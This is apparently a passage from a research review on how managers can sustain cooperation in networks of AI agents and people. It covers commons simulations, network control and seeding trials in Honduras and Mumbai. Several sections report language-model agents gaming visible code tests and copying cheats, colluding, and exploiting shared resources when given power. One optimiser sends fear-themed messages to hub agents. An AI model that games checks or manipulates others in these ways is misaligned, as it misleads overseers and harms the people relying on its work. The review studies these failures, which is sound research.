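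*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediation on a simulated network of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own gains. Each could trade with seven to nine neighbours, and could take a neighbour's goods without delivering its own in return. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including penalties from a central authority and a rule that let agents cut their own links. Mediation held up best as they added disruptive agents, up to 16 in all. The most effective attack they could devise lowered honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not stop trade. The mediator handled only the trades that agents gave it, under rules they had voted for, so a manager of AI agents may not always need the power to compel them.

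### Sharing a resource

Teams of AI agents can also overuse shared resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that shares a daily pool of credits for software services. The usual test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known scenario, five agents fish from a lake, and the remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons. In 2024, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

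Newer results depend heavily on the version of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of four GPT-4o agents preserved the resource in every run. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026), where the resource regrew at an unpredictable rate, groups of eight GPT-4o agents never preserved it without a leader. A survival rate from one version is therefore weak evidence of how much help a group would need in another.

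In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round. The study tested eight models, most of them small or mid-sized. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% with them, though the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. When the lake could eventually support only four agents, laws raised that share from 0% to just 2.5%.

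Two changes to this harsher game resemble powers a manager might have. Adding a reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, raised the share to 27.5%, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share to 15.0%, which was not a significant improvement.

Koster and colleagues' games with people had an outside manager who divided the resource, but none of these experiments did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates what a planner would do for four language-model agents that share an energy reserve, but only as a benchmark that the agents never see. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language-model planner sets tax rates for 100 language-model workers, who choose how many hours to work. The planner does not control who interacts with whom.

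### Choosing links and key agents

Even fewer experiments have a manager choose links, as the one in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* did.

The starting network seems to affect cooperation. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight agents play the donation game with the costs and benefits that McKee and colleagues used, and let the agents change their own links. Groups of the small model Gemma3 cooperated 19% of the time on a type of network that began with about six links per agent, and 76% on a random type that began with about 2.5. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation to the random structure, but an agent with fewer neighbours also gives up less by cooperating. A manager could test whether the number of links explains the difference by changing that number while keeping the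 type of network the same.

*NetworkGames* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on choosing key agents. Every node was a language-model agent with an assigned personality. On scale-free networks, changing the personalities of the hubs, which made up less than 10% of the agents, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

Managers can also use links to contain errors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, estimate which agents are likely to state falsehoods before any of them communicate. Agent i's risk is

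hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) Πⱼ (1 − tⱼᵢhⱼ),

where πᵢ is the chance that it makes an error by itself and tⱼᵢ is the chance that it adopts an error from neighbour j. For example, an agent with a 5% risk of its own that listens to one neighbour with an 80% risk, and adopts half of that neighbour's errors, has a total risk of 43%. Silencing the neighbour returns it to 5%. The cost is that the agent also loses anything useful the neighbour had to say. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which communication improves reasoning but also ties the agents' failures together.

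### What a manager can do with AI agents that it cannot do with people

Copies of one model tend to reason alike, which can make coordination easy. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five GovSim agents prompted to consider their roles each decided to catch 10 tons from a full lake. Together they caught 50 tons, exactly what the lake could replace, though none of them had proposed that total. The choice of model can matter more than any rewiring of the network. In Fardnia and colleagues' experiments, groups of Mistral agents always cooperated, whatever network they started on.

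Instructions are easy to change, but their effects are hard to predict. Fardnia and colleagues' agents cooperated 65% of the time under neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% even when told to maximise their own. In Rehm's tests, one added sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Yet the written ban on collusion had almost no effect on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' firms. A factual statement can also increase cheating. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 6% of agents that weren't told this.

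A manager can inspect all the agents' work, as Vaid's reviewer did when it caught nearly every cheat. It can also replace an agent that has seen something harmful. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not far above the 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Replacement would not help if the new agent could read the old record.

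Interventions that work for people may fail for AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with language-model agents in a game where players contribute tokens and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of the agents, some of which punished the most generous players.

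### Shared weaknesses and faulty managers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists network effects among the factors that can lead AI agents to miscoordinate, fight or collude. Some of these effects are worse when the agents are copies of the same model. Five agents that each fail independently on 10% of tasks will all fail together on one task in 100,000, while five copies that fail on the same tasks will all fail together on one in ten. A manager that uses the same model as its agents may also share their blind spots.

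Mixing models should reduce this risk, and a model that resists cheating might block its spread. But Vaid's silent honest agents made up a quarter of each network, and cheating still reached 30% of the other agents. It may also be hard to know which model to trust. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

A manager with a poor objective can do damage even if it raises cooperation. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) used a language model to propose messages to 80 simulated agents whose behavior followed a formula. When the system selected messages only for their expected effect on cooperation, it sent intense, fear-themed messages to the hubs and reached 87% cooperation. With limits on themes, claims and intensity, it reached 77%. The experimenters had designed most of the candidate messages to break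 these limits, so the result is better evidence about the objective than about what the model would propose unprompted.

Faulkner and colleagues tested leaders that proposed a policy, reported on the harvest and also fished. 90% of GPT-4o groups survived with a leader instructed to value the group's gains as well as its own. None survived with a competitive leader, and most collapsed in the first cycle. The competitive leader also took about 35 of the 100 available units, so its policies may not have been the main cause of the collapses.

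In Borah's experiments, every agent in a group ran on the same model, which separates the effects of power from those of character. One agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same catch limit as the others, or a "king", which could take everything that was left.

| Runs in which the resource lasted | Four equal agents | One boss | One king |
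|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A king, the agent in charge, profits from the resource, unlike an outside manager with no stake in it, so the results are more relevant to a company that puts one of its agents in charge of the others. With GPT-5, the resource survived every run when there was a limit on what the king could take and was lost in every run when there wasn't, though each condition had only five runs.

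## When an intervention works in a new network, population or domain

In Borah's experiments, groups with a boss always preserved the shared resource with GPT-5 and never with GPT-4o-mini. Testing the arrangement on GPT-5 alone would not have revealed that it fails with GPT-4o-mini.

Transfer is the success of an intervention somewhere other than where its designers developed it. A manager can reuse a finished policy as it stands, or reuse only the method and train a new policy for the new setting. Reusing the method is easier, because training can correct for whatever has changed, but it requires a simulation or data from the new setting. The evidence needed also depends on what has changed:

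| What changes | What a convincing test looks like |
|---|---|
| The network | The same policy on networks that played no part in its design, including types it has not met |
| The size | The same policy on larger populations, with the manager's authority stated per agent |
| The period | Runs as long as the intended use, with the share that collapse as well as the average |
| The population | A trial with the actual agents, or at least with agents that learn in a different way |
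| The game or domain | A comparison in the new setting with a simple rule and with no manager |

Tests of the first three kinds are easy to run in simulations, yet surprisingly few researchers report them. Tests on a new population are even rarer. McKee and colleagues' manager passed one when they moved it from simulated players to real people, although they had fitted the simulated players to similar people.

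### New networks and longer games

Oin and colleagues trained a manager to divide resource pools in games of 200 rounds, on a fixed collection of regular, random, scale-free and small-world networks. (A small-world network has mostly local links and a few random shortcuts.) They then tested it on new networks of the same four types, in games of 20,000 rounds. They also tested M1 and M2, the two simpler rules they had distilled from the manager's decisions.

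The neural network at first raised cooperation and stocks on random and small-world networks, but both later declined and inequality rose sharply. M1 worked well on regular networks and poorly on the other three types. M2 kept cooperation and stocks high on all four types. Its Gini coefficients were about 0.28 on scale-free networks, 0.21 on random ones and 0.05 on small-world ones. These almost exactly match the values Oin and colleagues found when they forced everyone to cooperate and divided every pool equally.

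The test changed both the networks and the length of the game, so it does not show which change made the neural network perform worse. The longer game is at least part of the explanation, because even on the training networks, a few runs on random and small-world networks were already going badly between rounds 100 and 200. Training also gave little weight to later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 rounds ahead counted for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 rounds ahead for 0.004%. Running the training networks for 20,000 rounds and the new networks for 200 would separate the two causes.

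Short tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse in every 200 rounds. In 50 test games of 200 rounds each, there is a 61% chance of seeing no collapse. Over 20,000 rounds, only 37% of populations would survive.

M2's success over 20,000 rounds is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Agents in this model change their behaviour only by copying neighbours, so once everyone cooperates, defection can return only if somebody becomes too poor to cooperate. If a rule reaches full cooperation early, the remaining rounds test whether it keeps everyone out of poverty, but not whether it can contain new defectors. A version in which agents occasionally defect at random, as in Han and Tran-Thanh's model, would be a harder test.

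Oin and colleagues also changed four settings one at a time: the capacity of the pools, the randomness of imitation, the growth rate and the number of agents. With M2, cooperation, stocks and inequality stayed largely the same, while the neural network's results fluctuated more. Two of these tests need interpretation.

M1 and M2 both choose their mixture according to how rich a pool's members are. When the capacity changed, Oin and colleagues first divided every stock by the level it would reach under full cooperation. For agents with four neighbours, that level is about 443 units at the original capacity and would be about 216 at half of it, so a stock of 216 is middling in the first case and full in the second. Oin and colleagues describe this rescaling only for the two rules, so the neural network may have been tested without this help. To reuse M2, a manager would need to know the pools'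 capacity and how much agents contribute and consume.

Raising the growth rate is a mild change because the capacity limits how much a full pool can provide, but lowering it is much more serious. Agents start with 20 units, and on a regular network where each has four neighbours, stocks would shrink from the first round at any growth rate below about 0.38, even if everyone cooperated. M2's results hardly changed, so the rates tested were probably above this.

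### Why a simpler rule can carry over better

M2 did better than the neural network it imitates, probably because the neural network also uses figures for the whole population, such as its average stock and Gini coefficient. A new network can produce combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, and the neural network's response to them is unpredictable. M2 uses only the stocks and contributions of a pool's members and the degree of the agent at its centre. Whatever these are, it selects one of 46 fixed mixtures of three sensible ways to divide a pool. Each mixture is an average over many of the neural network's decisions, which probably removes some of its mistakes.

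M2 also classifies agents by their position relative to others. In the 50-agent network that supplied the data for M2, the best-connected group had 7 to 19 links each. In another network, the best-connected group is whichever agents have the most links. Agents can't be grouped this way if they all have the same number of links, and Oin and colleagues do not explain which group's mixtures M2 uses in that case.

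A simple rule can still fail in a new network. M1 is simpler than M2, but it failed wherever agents had different numbers of neighbours, because it could not treat hubs and peripheral agents differently. Its designers had fitted it to regular networks, where every agent had the same number of neighbours and this difference could not arise. A rule needs the information that is important in the new setting, which may include something that was constant in the old one.

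### From 20 agents to millions

Chen and Heydari's evidence comes from one game with one set of payoffs, on networks of 10 and 20 agents, though they describe their framework as versatile and applicable to many areas. They report no test of a manager trained on one network size or game and then used on another. They say the method can learn different policies for different payoffs, but that would mean retraining the manager.

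It is unclear whether a trained manager could even run on a network of a different size. In one passage, Chen and Heydari write that they join the descriptions of all nodes end to end. If each description had 16 numbers, 20 agents would produce a list of 320 and 21 agents a list of 336, which an ordinary neural network built for 320 numbers cannot accept. Renumbering the agents would also reorder the list, which could change the manager's decision even though the network was the same. But their formula for choosing the first node computes each node's Q-value from that node's description alone, which would work for any number of agents.

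The learner that chooses the second node may also be limited to a fixed population size, because it observes which agents are linked to the first node, and Chen and Heydari allow it to be an ordinary neural network, whose input normally has a fixed length. Averaging the descriptions instead of joining them would remove this limit, but one change per step would still achieve less in a larger population.

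FINDER, a program from 2020, shows that a policy can move to much larger networks. It looks for key players, the nodes whose removal does most to break up a network. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025), a study of interventions in criminal networks, describes its objective as minimising accumulated normalised connectivity:

R = (1/N) Σ σ(Gₖ) / σ(G).

Here G is the original network of N nodes, Gₖ is what remains after k removals, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N. The measure σ can be the size of the largest connected group. In a line of three nodes, if the centre is removed first, the largest group has 1, 1 and 0 nodes after successive removals, so R is (1/3)(1/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 0.22. If an end is removed first, the sizes are 2, 1 and 0, and R is 0.33.

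FINDER was trained on 200,000 artificial networks of 30 to 50 nodes. It then outperformed earlier methods on most of nine real networks, the largest with millions of nodes. It could be used on much larger networks because it scores every node with the same functions and represents the whole network by an extra artificial node linked to every real one. However, it did best when the same model had generated the training and test networks. Versions trained on scale-free networks did best on the real networks, most of which have hubs.

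Reusing a trained model can also change its task slightly. *Garbage in Garbage out* used the pretrained FINDER model to choose people to remove from criminal networks one at a time. On large networks, however, FINDER picks several nodes at once to save computation and does not rank them. According to the paper, these choices may therefore not be optimal for one-by-one removal.

A new objective usually seems to require new training. FINDER has four separately trained versions, two for each of two measures of connectivity, depending on whether the cost of removing a node varies. Many of the later programs that *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025) reviews are also specialised. DeepELE works with an epidemic model in which people can catch an infection repeatedly, ToupleGDD looks for the people who would spread information furthest, and AdaRisk looks for fragile nodes when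 the links are uncertain. PIANO comes with a set of pretrained models.

The nodes in FINDER's problem also make no choices, unlike agents who imitate one another. FINDER is good evidence that a graph neural network can handle large networks, but much weaker evidence that a policy for sustaining cooperation would work on networks of that size.

### The same links, but different targets

Which nodes a manager should target depends on how nodes respond to one another as well as on the links between them. *Dynamic patterns of information flow in complex networks* (Harush and Barzel, 2017) examines a range of nonlinear dynamics and shows that both factors determine the main routes information takes. In one common family of dynamics, information avoids the hubs and follows peripheral paths.

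Suppose a node receives one unit of support from each neighbour, S units in total, and one neighbour's support then rises slightly. The node passes the whole rise on to each of its other neighbours if its activity equals S, but only 1/(1 + S)² of the rise if its activity levels off as S/(1 + S).

| Total effect on the other neighbours, per unit of the rise | Activity is S | Activity is S/(1 + S) |
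|---|---|---|
| Hub with 20 neighbours | 19 | 0.04 |
| Peripheral node with 2 neighbours | 1 | 0.11 |

The hub passes on 19 times as much as the peripheral node in the first case and less than half as much in the second. The hub already receives so much support that a little more has almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues' method of finding driver nodes also relies on a map of the links. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) objected in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that this is not enough. They pointed out that a node's state often fades or grows by itself, which is represented mathematically as a link from the node to itself. If every node has such a link, the maximum matching can pair each node with itself. M then equals N, and one signal is enough to control any such network, although the manager may have to send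 it to several nodes.

The hub that points to three leaves needed three drivers under the original method. If the leaves' states fade at different rates, the manager can steer them separately through the hub alone by varying the signal over time, because each leaf retains the effect of past signals for longer or shorter than the others. If all three fade at the same rate, the manager needs three drivers again. Control may also be impractical when the rates are nearly equal, because it can require enormous signals.

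*Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) shows, for networks of nodes that switch on and off according to logical rules, that methods that use only the links to choose which nodes to control can choose too many, too few or the wrong ones. For example, suppose that two people influence a third. If the third cooperates whenever either of them does, the manager has to persuade only one person, but if the third waits for both, the manager has to persuade two, even though the links are the same.

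Rocha and Crépin's simulations of pollutants and living resources showed that what flows through the links also matters. Someone who copies a list of targets from one domain to another is therefore assuming that the nodes respond the same way in both.

### Targeted and random seeding in the field

Public health programmes often begin with a few people, called seeds, and rely on them to influence others. Trials of seeding are among the few large field experiments on choosing which nodes to target. They measure diffusion, the spread of knowledge or habits that mostly benefit the people who adopt them, so they are not direct evidence about cooperation.

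*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested a way to find well-connected people without mapping the network. The method picks a person at random, then picks one of that person's friends at random as the seed. Friends have more links on average than the people who name them. In a star with one centre and nine outer members, the average member has 1.8 links, while a friend chosen this way has 8.2 on average. On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of links, the method would do no better than picking people at random.

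Airoldi and Christakis ran a trial with 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. Some households received 22 months of visits about the health of mothers and children. They randomly assigned each village a share of households to visit, from none to all, and a method of choosing them. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among everyone in the villages, visited or not.

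Choosing friends was detectably more efficient than choosing at random for 34 of the 117 outcomes. It reduced the share of households that needed visits by an average of 7.4 percentage points. For example, to spread the belief that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal care, the programme had to visit 39% of households when it chose them at random but only 32% when it chose friends. The visits clearly improved 33 outcomes in the visited households. Choosing friends was more efficient for 12 of these, with an average reduction of 12.3 points.

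The standard of success was lenient. A share of households counted as sufficient if the village's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of villages where every household received visits. That is easy to achieve when the visits have little effect, and for 84 of the outcomes they had no clear effect even on the visited households. Knowledge about treating diarrhoea with zinc, for example, was only slightly higher in villages where everyone received visits (75.5%) than in villages without visits (68.7%).

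When Airoldi and Christakis adjusted for the visits completed, choosing friends was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9 points. The adjusted comparison is also less reliable than the main one, because the households that completed their visits were not chosen at random. The method seems to provide a modest gain at little cost. It helped more when few households received visits, and when the knowledge or habit was easy to adopt.

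A trial in Mumbai provides some evidence that the method works in another population. *Algorithms for seeding social networks* (2022) reports that researchers mapped the contacts of 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings and promoted iron-fortified salt against anaemia. In each building, they targeted either a random 20% of the women, friends of randomly chosen women, pairs of a random woman and her friend, or nobody. Targeting friends or pairs increased adoption.

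Seeding well-connected people does not always help. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) note in *The Influence “Paradox”* that some trials found it no better than random seeding, or worse for some outcomes. They argue that it becomes less effective as links concentrate on a few people, especially for behaviour that needs reinforcement. Suppose someone has four contacts and will adopt a new practice only when half of them have. If one of the four is a popular seed, a second contact must also adopt, which is less likely if the seed's contacts have few links to one another. Well-connected seeds may also be close together and waste effort on the same people, whereas choosing friends of random people spreads the seeds out.

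Hsiao and Christakis found support for this in theory, in simulations and in data from an earlier trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. The villages' networks were not experimentally assigned, so villages with concentrated links may also have differed in other ways. Still, managers have reason to check how a network's links are distributed before deciding to target hubs.

Applying results about diffusion to cooperation is less justified than applying results from Honduras to Mumbai. A household that learns to treat diarrhoea benefits even if no neighbour does the same, whereas cooperating in the donation game benefits only the neighbours. Suri and Watts found that cooperation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour in their networked public goods games. They noted that Fowler and Christakis had reported such spreading in 2010, but in an experiment that assigned players to new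 groups after every round. "Distance" in that analysis partly reflected a player's own past rather than a path between different people. Well-connected seeds may still help explain a cooperative scheme to others, but these trials are not evidence that people will copy a seed's costly behaviour.

### What to check before reusing an intervention

Six conditions account for most of the reversals in these studies, and a manager can check each one before intervening on a large scale.

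| Condition | How a difference can change the result | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of spillovers | Encouraging neighbours together works for complements and wastes money for substitutes | Encourage a few agents and see whether their neighbours do more or less |
| How agents adapt | The payment needed depends on which neighbours agents copy | Record whether agents who change follow high earners, the majority or neither |
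| Payoffs | Total welfare can rise while cooperation disappears | Calculate the objective for a sparse network of defectors |
| Network density | Extra links make cooperation harder if each one has a cost, but may help if not | Compare the average degree with b/c, if links have a cost |
| Authority | The same number of changes achieves less when agents imitate faster | Count the changes that agents accept for each opportunity they have to imitate |
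| Time span | A policy may be timed for a final round that a real group does not have | Run the policy for longer than its training and without a fixed end |

If one of these differs, the manager should retrain the policy or work out the rule again for the new setting. If the manager cannot measure one of them, a pilot that leaves some groups alone is the safer choice. The pilot must be large enough to reveal rare failures. If none of 20 pilot groups collapses, each group's risk of collapse could still be as high as about 14%.
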